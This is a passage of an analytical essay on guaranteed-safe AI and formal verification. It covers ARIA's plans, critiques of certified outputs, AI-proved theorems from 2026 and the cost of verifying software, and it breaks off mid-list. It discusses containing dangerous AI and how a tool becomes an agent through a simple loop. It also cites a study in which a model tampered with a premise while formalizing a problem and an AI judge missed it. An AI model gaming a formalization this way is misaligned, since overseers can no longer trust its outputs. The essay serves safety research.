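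Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, compares the effort she proposes to the work before the year 2000, when thousands of teams fixed software that couldn't handle the new date. She cites HACMS, an American military programme whose verified flight software withstood expert attackers, as evidence that the method works. ARIA estimates that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year, because attacks purely on software account for 30–40% of the several trillion that cyberattacks cost worldwide. The estimate assumes the proofs would stop practically all such attacks, and it leaves out attackers who trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with suppliers' software.

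### A plan that doesn't need everyone to agree

The new plan is much less ambitious than the original, in which certified outputs would have been part of a worldwide arrangement that kept dangerous AI contained until people could handle it. That might have been pivotal if it had worked. In the new plan, certified outputs are meant to limit the damage from dangerous AI that may well be uncontained.

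The technical idea has barely changed, since people would still rely on the checker and not on the AI. The plan has also become easier to carry out, because a verified firewall protects a power station whatever AI developers do, while a gatekeeper treaty fails if one major developer ignores it. Somebody still has to persuade the operators of thousands of power stations to install one, which is an ordinary problem of sales, regulation and maintenance.

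Dalrymple himself has moved further, from treating AI like uranium to relying on many AI systems being good. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he says a worldwide slowdown is no longer viable, mainly because China is trying to make its own advanced chips. He now expects both rogue AIs and plenty of trustworthy ones, and wants formal tools so that the trustworthy ones can prove things to each other and form a defensive coalition. He puts the probability of doom below 5%, largely because recent models have impressed him as wise in long conversations, though he admits he can't pass this evidence on to anyone else.

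Ammann relies on this much less, but she hasn't eliminated it. One of her programme's open questions is whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The proof checker doesn't need that assumption, but AI systems also help people write the specifications and the world models. If one of them persuades the engineers that the town never uses more than 30 cubic metres of water an hour, the checker won't test whether that is true.

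## The view that verification is good engineering but cannot replace general-purpose AI

Some people who like formal methods and would welcome the verified firewalls Ammann wants still think her colleagues claim far too much. Zac Hatfield-Dodds is the clearest example. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million software developers use to search for inputs that break their programs. He declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he disagreed with many of its central claims.

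Hatfield-Dodds starts his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* by arguing that proving anything useful about a large neural network itself is hopeless, since even a small language model contains billions of numbers. His opponents mostly accept this, and Ammann and Omohundro want to check the network's outputs instead. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but he denies that this could replace work on the safety of general-purpose AI. He says that restricting AI to this use, instead of building general-purpose AI, would be both uncompetitive and unstable.

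### What explicit software does badly

Verified software consists of explicit instructions, and Hatfield-Dodds doubts that these will beat machine learning at the things machine learning does best. For example, a programmer can write down the rule that a hospital's infusion pump should never deliver more than the maximum dose. But the hospital would also like an AI to read its scans, and nobody knows how to write good rules for recognising a tumour. Hatfield-Dodds would happily use explicit software wherever it works better. He expects that it won't for some jobs, and people will still have to deal with the risks of the AI that does those.

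The work that cannot be verified probably accounts for a disproportionate share of the risk. An AI that supplies proven code for a pump has little room to cause harm. Nobody has a specification for advising a government minister or running an open-ended research project, and an AI doing either job has much more room to cause harm. Certifying half of all AI work could therefore remove much less than half of the risk.

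Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* returns to the idea of deploying proved code instead of neural networks. This could leave fewer tasks that verification can't cover, if an AI can write out what a network has learned. Tegmark says that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a better way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write a program and then verify it, rather than send him along to steer.

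Tegmark conjectures that the fraction of a network's knowledge that can be extracted this way grows with intelligence. Cats can't write code, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs, so something close to superintelligence might be able to convert far more.

Comparing cats with humans is weak evidence that more intelligent beings can explain more of what they know. A radiologist is far cleverer than a cat and still can't write down exactly how she recognises a tumour. An AI might do better, since it could study every number in a neural network, whereas nobody can examine a brain in that detail. But even if it produced a readable program for finding tumours, a proof could establish that the program never crashes and always answers within a second, but not that it identifies tumours correctly, because nobody has a formal definition of what a tumour looks like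 on a scan. Rocket guidance is much easier to verify because physicists can write down both how the rocket moves and where it should end up.

Tegmark reports rapid progress on the related task of proving that programs meet their specifications. When people supplied both the program and the specification, AI found a proof in 96% of cases, up from 68% a year earlier. When they supplied only the specification, AI wrote a program and proved it correct in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. He expects these rates to keep rising. But they measure how often AI succeeds when somebody has already written the specification, so even a rate of 100% would be little evidence about how much of a network's knowledge can be written as a specification.

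Timing is also a problem, as Tegmark and Omohundro themselves noted in their 2023 paper. An AI may need at least human-level intelligence before it can turn all its knowledge into code, and some researchers think that by then it would be too late.

### One loop from a tool to an agent

The instability argument is about what customers would do with an AI that only answers questions. Suppose a company releases one, and a customer who owns a robot writes a short program:

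1. Send the AI the robot's latest sensor readings and ask which action would be best, written as commands that the robot accepts.
2. Run the commands.
3. Go back to step 1.

The company released only a tool, but the customer has turned it into an agent by adding a loop. Hatfield-Dodds says that, in general, this trivial loop is the only difference between a tool and an agent.

A strict proof requirement would block this program, because "best" isn't a formal specification. But the customer could ask for something more precise, such as commands that move the robot's arm to a given position without hitting anything in a given model of the room. The AI can prove that its commands do this, so the loop works again. The resulting agent is narrower, since it can pursue only goals that somebody has written as mathematics, but those goals can still be harmful.

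Omohundro replied to the talk in a comment on Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He argues that an AI doesn't need its own goals to be useful. An AI that accepted only formally stated problems and returned only solutions with proofs, he says, would solve any problem people want solved just as well as one with its own goals.

The part about goals is plausible, since a program can find the shortest route between two towns without having goals of its own. But "any problem" is too broad, because someone deciding which of three candidates to hire has a problem they want solved but no formal statement of it.

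Even when a problem can be stated formally, someone has to write the formal statement, and if an AI does it, people have to trust the translation. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two models on translating 303 logic problems into formal language and then proving them. Some translations were unfaithful, and the AI judge checking for such errors missed a case in which a model had tampered with a premise. The experiment is small, but no proof checker would catch such an error. A review of 38 studies of AI agents, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), likewise finds that automatic translations usually have correct grammar but often have the wrong meaning.

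The same review describes a difficulty with checking an agent's actions as it works. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to safely completed tasks. An agent changing someone's flight, for example, might cancel the old ticket and then be blocked from paying for the new one, leaving the passenger with no flight.

A more basic problem is that a gatekeeper restrains an AI only while the AI's owner keeps the gatekeeper in place. Omohundro doesn't dispute that people can easily turn a powerful tool into a powerful agent. He says the problem would be simpler if powerful AI required trillion-dollar data centres, which governments could regulate. But he points to small models that were good at mathematics by early 2025, and worries that an AI running on a phone may be powerful enough to cause harm. He therefore wants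 infrastructure that no AI can subvert, whatever the AI's developer does.

This is a sensible response, but it abandons the goal of keeping AI systems as tools. It assumes dangerous agents will exist and aims to leave them less to break into. ARIA adopted roughly this position after changing course.

### The proofs that nobody has produced

Hatfield-Dodds and Andrew Dickson wrote the two critiques that Ammann considers the most substantive. Dickson argues that proving a drone can't crash would be worth a fortune to its manufacturer, regardless of any worries about AI. If such proofs were remotely practical, he says, several examples should come to mind, but none do.

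The closest case Dickson discusses is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out design errors in the computer system that helped it land. The guarantee covered the system's internal logic, but not the physical process of landing or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave the other 80%.

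How much the absence proves depends on its cause. A few years ago nobody had a verified version of zlib either, mainly because of the labor required. Once an AI could do that work, the proof soon appeared. Dickson answers that AI helps mostly with the proving, but guarantees about the physical world also need accurate models and measurements, which often don't exist. Omohundro grants that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he expects stronger attackers to increase the demand for proofs, and AI that is better at mathematics to make them easier to produce.

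Ammann disputes the premise, citing existing or near-future uses in passenger aviation and railways. She adds that a model can be accurate without being exact, as with the range for the town's water use. Dickson would reply that these are still guarantees about a model. He seems right to doubt that anyone will soon prove that a drone can never hurt a person. His argument is much weaker against a proof that the drone's controller can handle any wind up to a stated speed, and it hardly applies to software.

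In 2024 Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, published *Provably Safe AI*, a list of 14 useful projects. The eighth is a mechanical lock that can be proved impossible to pick. Hatfield-Dodds predicted that either nobody would attempt it or the attempt would fail, and he offered to stake up to $10,000 on this at odds of up to ten to one.

Omohundro said he wasn't into betting, but Goldhaber agreed to the conditions, leaving only the size of the stake to confirm. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a lock design with a proof that nobody can pick it, and at least three working copies. If the locks exist, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 provided credible experts have tried and failed to pick one. The lock must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the experts must have the design in advance.

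As of 5 December 2026 the bet is unsettled, since the first deadline is the end of the month. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried to build the lock, that will be evidence of a lack of interest more than evidence that the lock is impossible. Commenters also pointed out that "picking" is hard to define. A proof against every known technique wouldn't cover a new device that opens the lock in a way the designers never considered, which is the kind of attack people expect from a very capable AI.

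### Feasible in one place, important in another

Hatfield-Dodds also criticizes how people argue for guaranteed safe AI. To show that it is feasible, they choose closed, well-understood domains that exclude natural language, but they argue that it is important because current and near-future AI, much of which works in natural language, needs rigorous guarantees. He sees another inconsistency in presenting the approach as a complement to current practice while calling that practice irresponsible. He admits that the conflicting claims often come from different people.

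Dalrymple and colleagues argue that their approach is necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate, but Ammann, a co-author, says in a later post that people should combine it with current methods. The complaint of inconsistency applies less to Ammann's own case, because she thinks the approach matters mainly in critical infrastructure, where she also considers it feasible.

He is less fair about monitoring. He calls it an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. Ammann's guarantees depend on a world model, so they need a monitor, as the water tank did. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, monitoring is the only approach to checking agents' plans that anyone has demonstrated in commercial use, though it gives guarantees only one or a few steps ahead.

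Another commenter on Ammann's post, a self-described fan of formal verification who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs from specifications), raised a harder objection. The commenter asked how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology, one of the dangers Ammann had in mind. If the plan was not to build such systems, the commenter said, Ammann should say so. If the plan was to use them only for tasks with provably correct and unique answers, the commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work that would be.

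Someone else in the thread sketched a way to specify psychological safety, based on the assumption that people can safely receive some number of bits from a hostile AI. The AI could send at most one bit per use, and people would stop using it when the total reached the limit. Nobody knows a safe limit. If it were 1,000, people could ask a thousand yes-or-no questions and then never use the AI again, so it would be a poor substitute for a chatbot. Ammann's post gives no figure for the fraction of work, and the closest available figure is Dalrymple's later estimate of 5–12% of GDP.

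### Restricting all AI or only some of it

That estimate gives little support to the claim that everybody should restrict powerful AI to certified outputs, because most of the economy would then have to do without powerful AI. It better supports the claim that people should do some AI work this way while others go on using unrestricted AI. Even 5% of GDP would be an enormous business, and nobody would have to give anything up.

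Hatfield-Dodds's two main arguments are strong against the universal claim, which could hold only if governments enforced the restriction on every developer or if rivals kept to a deal like the one Dalrymple originally hoped for. Neither argument weakens the partial claim much. A hospital that buys a verified pump can still use a neural network to read its scans, and the pump stays within its maximum dose even if somebody elsewhere runs a chatbot in a loop. Dickson's argument applies to the partial claim too, because the lack of a model of the physical world is a problem for anyone who wants a proof about it, however few people take part.

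Verification is already useful in some ordinary engineering. Miranda notes that Amazon's cloud division uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. Many practitioners support doing more of this, though they have reservations. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post by people who have written formal code for years, broadly agrees that verification is an obvious use for AI. But it warns that formal code can be sloppy too, which matters especially to anyone who hopes to train a superintelligence by rewarding formally correct reasoning.

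The partial claim is also much more modest, since a verified pump doesn't make unrestricted AI elsewhere any safer. Hatfield-Dodds says better software security would be great but isn't really an AI safety agenda, although it could be part of one. Other commenters thought he drew the line in the wrong place. A careful company might build a powerful AI that behaves well and plan to use it to reduce the danger from everyone else's AI. If a hostile government can steal a copy and use it for the opposite purpose, the plan may fail, however well the company trained the original.

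## What AI-proved mathematics has delivered so far

In 2026 AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Alice wanted from her oracle in Yudkowsky's dialogue, and hundreds of other theorems. These results provide some evidence on whether proofs alone change much, but the evidence is only a few months old and covers only mathematics, one of the four kinds of certified output.

### From ten theorems to the Riemann hypothesis

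On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, such as how densely spheres can fill a high-dimensional space, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The model that found the arguments also wrote a Lean proof of each one. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding the solutions took roughly $2,000 of computation.

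AI solved a much more famous problem on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that it can, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force acting on it is smooth. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 AI agents and finished 88 hours after the effort began. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

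*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a blog post, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize the 166-page paper, or 800 hours a page. This rough guess assumes that a page of research is 20 times as hard to formalize as a page of an undergraduate textbook. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the job would have taken one person working full time more than six years.

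The Lean proof also differs from the written one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that demonstrates the mismatch. This doesn't undermine the theorem, because the checker accepted a valid proof of it. But anyone who reads the written proof to learn why the theorem is true can't rely on the checker to have caught its mistakes.

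OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 problems. These were about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had tried, and most results took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. By late November the collection had grown to 730 manuscripts, and about 42% of its main results had formal proofs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026). In a blog post that month, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warned that many of the October results had not yet gone through the strictest tests for altered statements and kernel bugs, as Torres notes.

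OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The cause was a sign error, which a proof checker would have caught, but none of the three had a formal proof.

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. In the summer a research version of Claude tried and failed to prove it, but raised the proportion of the Riemann zeta function's zeros known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean and has no readable version. Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted in *AI Just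 Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

Dozens of people compiled the code within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof after four checks:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
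4. The proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers.

Two of those checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. That is reassuring four months after a kernel bug let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Mathematicians can be confident that the Riemann hypothesis is true, as certified outputs are meant to ensure, though nobody yet understands why it is.

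People accepted the final result without trusting the AI, but they gave the AI much more freedom while it worked on the proof than Alice would give her oracle. Alpöge guided Claude for months, and OpenAI's agents could run code and read a saved copy of the internet.

### What followed outside mathematics

Almost all the documented consequences of AI-proved mathematics are within mathematics and the theory of computing. OpenAI lists five papers that build on an AI disproof, in May, of Paul Erdős's conjecture about distances between points. Their subjects include sums and products of real numbers and how long it takes to find the two points in a set that are furthest apart. In October AI proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and human experts then worked through the argument. One mathematician called the implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann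 Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis has larger consequences of the same sort. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of these now hold without that assumption. But *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) says that the proof won't change many people's lives or produce some magical new technology.

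The Navier–Stokes result concerns a particular vortex that shrinks and speeds up under a specially constructed force. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather, but nobody seems to have changed an aircraft design because of this result.

OpenAI drew a practical conclusion about AI from the Navier–Stokes proof, writing that building AI systems that people can steer might require "more deliberate choices about the pace of progress". If that leads to a slowdown, it could matter more than anything people learn about fluids from the theorem. But the slowdown would be a response to what the proof revealed about the model, which people could have learned without restricting AI to certified outputs.

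### How a faster algorithm can save nothing

The matrix result of 24 November looks more likely to matter in practice. Matrices are rectangular tables of numbers, and multiplying them is most of the work of training and running AI. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Other methods need a lower power of n, and the lowest power that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to is called the exponent of matrix multiplication.

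By 2024 researchers had shown that the exponent of matrix multiplication was at most about 2.371. OpenAI lowered this bound to 9/4, or 2.25, in October, and in November it proved that no method can do better (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

For n = 10,000, the three exponents give these numbers of operations if one ignores constants:

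- Exponent 3: 10,000^3 = 1 trillion.
- Exponent 2.37: 10,000^2.37, or about 3 billion.
- Exponent 2.25: 10,000^2.25 = 1 billion.

Lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 saves a factor of 10,000^0.12, or about 3. That would be worth a lot of money to anyone running a data centre.

But the actual number of operations is roughly C × n^2.25, where C is a constant that depends on the method. If the new method's constant is more than three times the old one's, the new method is slower at this size. The schoolbook method's constant is about 1, so the new method is faster than the schoolbook method only when n^0.75 is greater than the new method's C. If that C were a million, n would have to exceed 100 million, and each matrix would have at least 10 quadrillion entries.

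OpenAI's October proof showed that suitable algorithms exist but didn't give one. Four weeks later, Pass (2026) explicitly constructed one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* and called it "galactic", computer scientists' term for an algorithm whose constants are too large for it to be practical on any realistic input.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two matrices, each divided into a 2-by-2 grid of blocks, with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating the method inside each block gives an exponent of log₂ 7, or about 2.81. A method that multiplies v-by-v grids with r block multiplications has the exponent log_v r. A 16-by-16 method with 512 multiplications, instead of the usual 4,096, would therefore give exactly 9/4, but no known 16-by-16 method comes close to using so few.

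Pass's recipes get many multiplications of polynomials out of fewer, and a number c controls how good they can become. With enough variables and enough repetitions, they reach any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

This is about 2.37 for c = 10 and 2.26 for c = 100, and it approaches 2.25 as c grows, but the recipes grow too. With c = 100 and just ten variables, a single packing step involves 100^10 polynomial multiplications. That is 100 million times the trillion ordinary multiplications the schoolbook method needs for the whole job at n = 10,000.

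Maier concludes that the result wouldn't change practical computing. But the lower bound applies to matrices of ordinary size because it has no hidden constant. Any exact method for n = 10,000 needs at least half a billion multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. The Lean proof covers the exponent but not this precise count. On 5 December, Go Check Yourself reported in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) that it had rebuilt the Lean code behind the lower bound and passed it through two different checkers.

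A less impressive theorem might be more useful for speeding up software. Solomonik and Bläser (2026), in *Simultaneous Matrix Multiplication by Tensor Contraction Aggregation*, give algorithms of moderate size that beat Strassen's exponent and may have practical value, although their exponents are far from the record.

An even more dramatic example appeared in late October. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. The exponential time hypothesis, proposed in 1999, is that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any c above zero.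 Anthropic followed with its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies supplied Lean proofs.

People can translate problems in scheduling, chip design and code-breaking into 3-SAT, so a fast way of solving it would be very important. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the better of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store a problem that large. So far, the refutation's only effect is to remove the basis for many arguments that other problems are hard.

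Later work may shrink these numbers. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) already tries to shrink them for Anthropic's version. But a formal proof that an algorithm is fast for large enough inputs can hold even if those inputs are far larger than any used in practice. Anyone who wants a useful algorithm has to include in the specification the input size at which it must be fast.

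### Theorems that could matter strategically

Even if the threefold saving on matrices worked in practice, it might not be good news, because it would make AI cheaper to train and help careless developers as much as careful ones.

A security proof for encryption would be easier to welcome. Ideally, it would show that nobody can break a widely used system with any feasible amount of computation. Such a proof would probably have to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Cryptographers therefore usually prove only that anyone who could break the system could also solve a problem that experts believe is hard.

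One of OpenAI's August results is about a problem of this kind, the closest vector problem. It asks which point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, is nearest to a given location. OpenAI's model proved that it is hard to find even an approximate answer within a certain margin of error. The leading encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers rely on related lattice problems being hard.

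That is relevant evidence, but it doesn't prove that any system in use is secure. The theorem concerns the hardest cases, while encryption relies on randomly generated ones, and the usual arguments connecting the two involve much looser approximations. A theorem that weakened encryption could matter just as much, but by doing harm.

None of the results above answers a question in alignment theory, where a proof could help most directly. Part of what the field lacks is exact problem statements. The Clay Mathematics Institute published one for the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000, in four versions, and OpenAI gave different versions to different groups of agents. Nobody has published anything comparable for, say, an AI that builds successors it can trust. People chose the problems that AI solved in 2026 from fields that already had plenty of precise ones, so the year's results give little reason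 to think that Bob was wrong about knowing which theorem to ask for.

### How long to wait for the benefits

Arbital's entry on pivotal acts named proving the Riemann hypothesis as something that wouldn't count as one. Someone has now proved it, and the same companies are still racing to build the same systems, with no better way of confirming those systems' goals. If the standard is a pivotal act, which is the strictest one, sceptics were right that the proof would not meet it.

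The reply is that two weeks is far too short a time to judge a theorem. Yates compares the Riemann hypothesis to the structure of the atom, which people understood before anyone had nuclear power. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that AI's mathematical ability could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. The mathematicians who advise OpenAI called its October release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

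This reply has some historical support. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory. In 1977 three researchers used it to create an encryption system that later protected much of the internet. But with a similar delay, this year's theorems would not become useful until the 2060s, and most people who worry about advanced AI expect the danger much sooner.

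So the reply depends on AI shortening the delay as well. There are small signs of this within mathematics, where Pass took only four weeks to turn OpenAI's existence proof into an explicit algorithm. There is no sign yet of a theorem from 2026 being used in a hospital or a power station. Some proofs may also be slow to yield ideas, because people first have to extract them from millions of lines of Lean.

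Hardly anyone picked these problems for their usefulness, so none of this rules out a material contribution from certified outputs. The fall in the cost of formal proof may matter more than any of the theorems. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* points out that the same methods could verify that a company's security policies are consistent.

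## What it would cost to verify the world's critical software

For decades, proving a program correct took far more work than writing it. Work on the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years and produced 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). CompCert is a compiler with a proof that it preserves the meaning of the C programs it turns into machine instructions. That proof took six person-years, according to the astrangeattractor blog post *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* It is eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

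The seL4 developers estimated that, knowing what they knew by the end, they could have done the work in 8 person-years. That would still be only about 1,100 lines of verified code per person per year. *lf-lean*, a report from the formal-methods company Theorem, gives a median of 2,558 lines for landmark projects. At those rates, people verified only a few small programs where a failure would be disastrous.

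### How the cost grows with the size of a program

Linux, the kernel inside most servers and every Android phone, has about 40 million lines of code, 4,000 times as many as seL4 if seL4 is rounded up to 10,000 lines. If the work of a proof grows in proportion to the size of the program, verifying Linux would take 4,000 × 8 = 32,000 person-years. That would be a huge project but a conceivable one, since a 2008 estimate put the work of writing Linux at 7,500 person-years.

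But astrangeattractor argues that the cost probably grows much faster, by combining three findings from earlier research:

1. The effort is proportional to the length of the proof.
2. The length of the proof grows with the square of the length of the specification.
3. The length of the specification is roughly proportional to the length of the code, at least for the parts of seL4.

Together these imply that the effort grows with the square of the code size. If a program with L lines took P person-years to verify, one with n lines would take P × (n/L)². For Linux, P is 8 and n/L is 4,000, which gives 128 million person-years.

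One plausible reason for a square law is that every part of a kernel must respect certain rules, such as never giving one program access to another's memory. If a kernel has 100 functions and 20 rules, showing that every function respects every rule takes 2,000 small proofs. If the kernel doubles in size, to 200 functions and 40 rules, it takes 8,000.

Now suppose AI makes people 100 times as productive at proving things.

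| How effort grows with code size | Linux, without AI | Linux, with a 100-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 32,000 person-years | 320 person-years |
| With the square | 128 million person-years | 1.28 million person-years |

Under the square law, verifying Linux with the speed-up would take 40 times as much work as verifying it without AI under the linear law. Making a team 100 times as productive would also let it verify a program only ten times as large. If seL4's 20 person-years are the starting point, 7,500 person-years would be enough to verify about 200,000 lines without AI and 2 million with it, both far short of Linux. (The blog rounds these down to 100,000 and 1 million.)

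So knowing which law is right matters more than knowing exactly how fast AI will be. There is little evidence for the square law, and the calculation extrapolates from a single project. Dividing up the work may also avoid the square law. If engineers could split Linux into 4,000 pieces of 10,000 lines each, and each piece relied only on a short description of what its neighbours do, they would need 4,000 proofs the size of seL4's, and the effort would again grow in proportion to the amount of code. It is doubtful that anyone can split Linux this neatly, because nobody designed it for that.

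Theorem's experiment shows how much dividing the work can help. The company used AI to translate all 1,276 statements in a textbook on programming and proof from Rocq into Lean, with a proof that each translation is equivalent to the original. More than 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones. When a model tried to translate a statement along with all its dependencies, each extra dependency cut the success rate to about a third. At that rate, nine dependencies would make success about 20,000 times less likely, and no model succeeded with more than nine. Theorem then let the models treat earlier translations as settled and translate one new statement at a time. They translated 97% of the statements without help. People spent about 15 hours on six extremely hard ones, and the models then finished the rest.

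Theorem estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years for the whole job, and calls the result a 350-fold speed-up. That comparison counts human hours but not computing or the work of building the system. A textbook is also much tidier than a kernel, since its statements come in order and its dependencies are explicit. And each proof shows that the new version matches the old one, so any mistake in the old one would carry over to the new one.

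### 180 million lines in a few weeks

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem tried something similar on software that people actually use. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines. They are 900 times as long as seL4's proof, and the work took a few weeks.

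Writing 123 specifications by hand would have been slow, but the researchers found a way to avoid it. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program enormous numbers of strange inputs and waiting for it to crash. Every fuzz test already implies a statement about what should never happen. The method turns this into a theorem:

1. Take an existing fuzz test, a small program that passes its input to part of a library, such as the code that opens an image file.
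2. Compile the test and the library together into instructions for RISC-V, a type of processor with a fairly simple instruction set.
3. State as a theorem that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. (An assertion is a condition that a programmer has written into the code, such as "this length is never negative".)
4. Have Claude write a proof, and have Rocq's kernel check it.

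The theorem covers every input under 64 MB, whereas a fuzzer can try billions of inputs out of a total number that has more than 150 million digits.

The property is the absence of certain faults, which is much weaker than full correctness. An image library that turned every photograph upside down would satisfy it, unless an assertion in the test ruled this out. The theorems cover the 239 entry points where the fuzz tests call the libraries, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that they don't show the libraries are otherwise free of bugs. Claude couldn't prove every target it attempted, and it sometimes had to fix bugs in the code before the theorem became true.

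A typical binary had about 18,000 instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). These programs are small, so the project's total cost was the sum of many small costs. The project therefore shows how cheap proofs have become, but it provides little evidence about whether the square law would apply to a program the size of Linux.

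### The computer in the theorem and the computer on the desk

The proofs assume that each program contains its own copy of every library it needs, including musl, a small version of the standard C library. They also assume that it runs alone on a RISC-V processor, with a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and an idealised version of Linux. Hardly anybody uses the verified libraries this way. As Anthropic itself points out, most people run them on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically (the program loads its libraries when it starts) against glibc, a much more complicated C library. The bug fixes can help those people too, but the proofs don't cover their programs.

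A second team has measured how much harder verification is on an ordinary PC. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes the project, which two organisations began in mid-September. On x86, a plain C program using glibc typically runs about ten times as many different instructions before its own code begins as it would on RISC-V with musl. Part of that start-up is comparing two pieces of text, which musl does on RISC-V in 14 instructions with four jumps. The version that glibc selected for the team's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because it is optimised to compare many characters at once.

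By the end of October the team had a proof about a complete run of one such program, from the moment Linux starts it to the moment it exits. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The team proved that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. The proof doesn't rule out a crash during start-up, and it assumes one particular model of processor. On a different processor, glibc might use a different text-comparison routine and the proof wouldn't apply. Even with these limits, the work took six weeks, which is very quick for a problem this messy.

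Proofs about compiled code are longer than proofs about source code, but they also cover errors introduced by the compiler, and the same tools work for programs in any language.

### Proofs that go beyond not crashing

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, announced on 10 November, proves properties specific to one program. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied it to libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. People guide an AI agent as it writes the specification in Lean. Other agents then search for proofs without human help, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the specification that people approved.

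The theorems cover four properties:

- Authentication: each phone is really talking to the phone it thinks it is talking to.
- Handshake secrecy: nobody else can learn the key that two phones agree on when they first connect.
- Forward secrecy: someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
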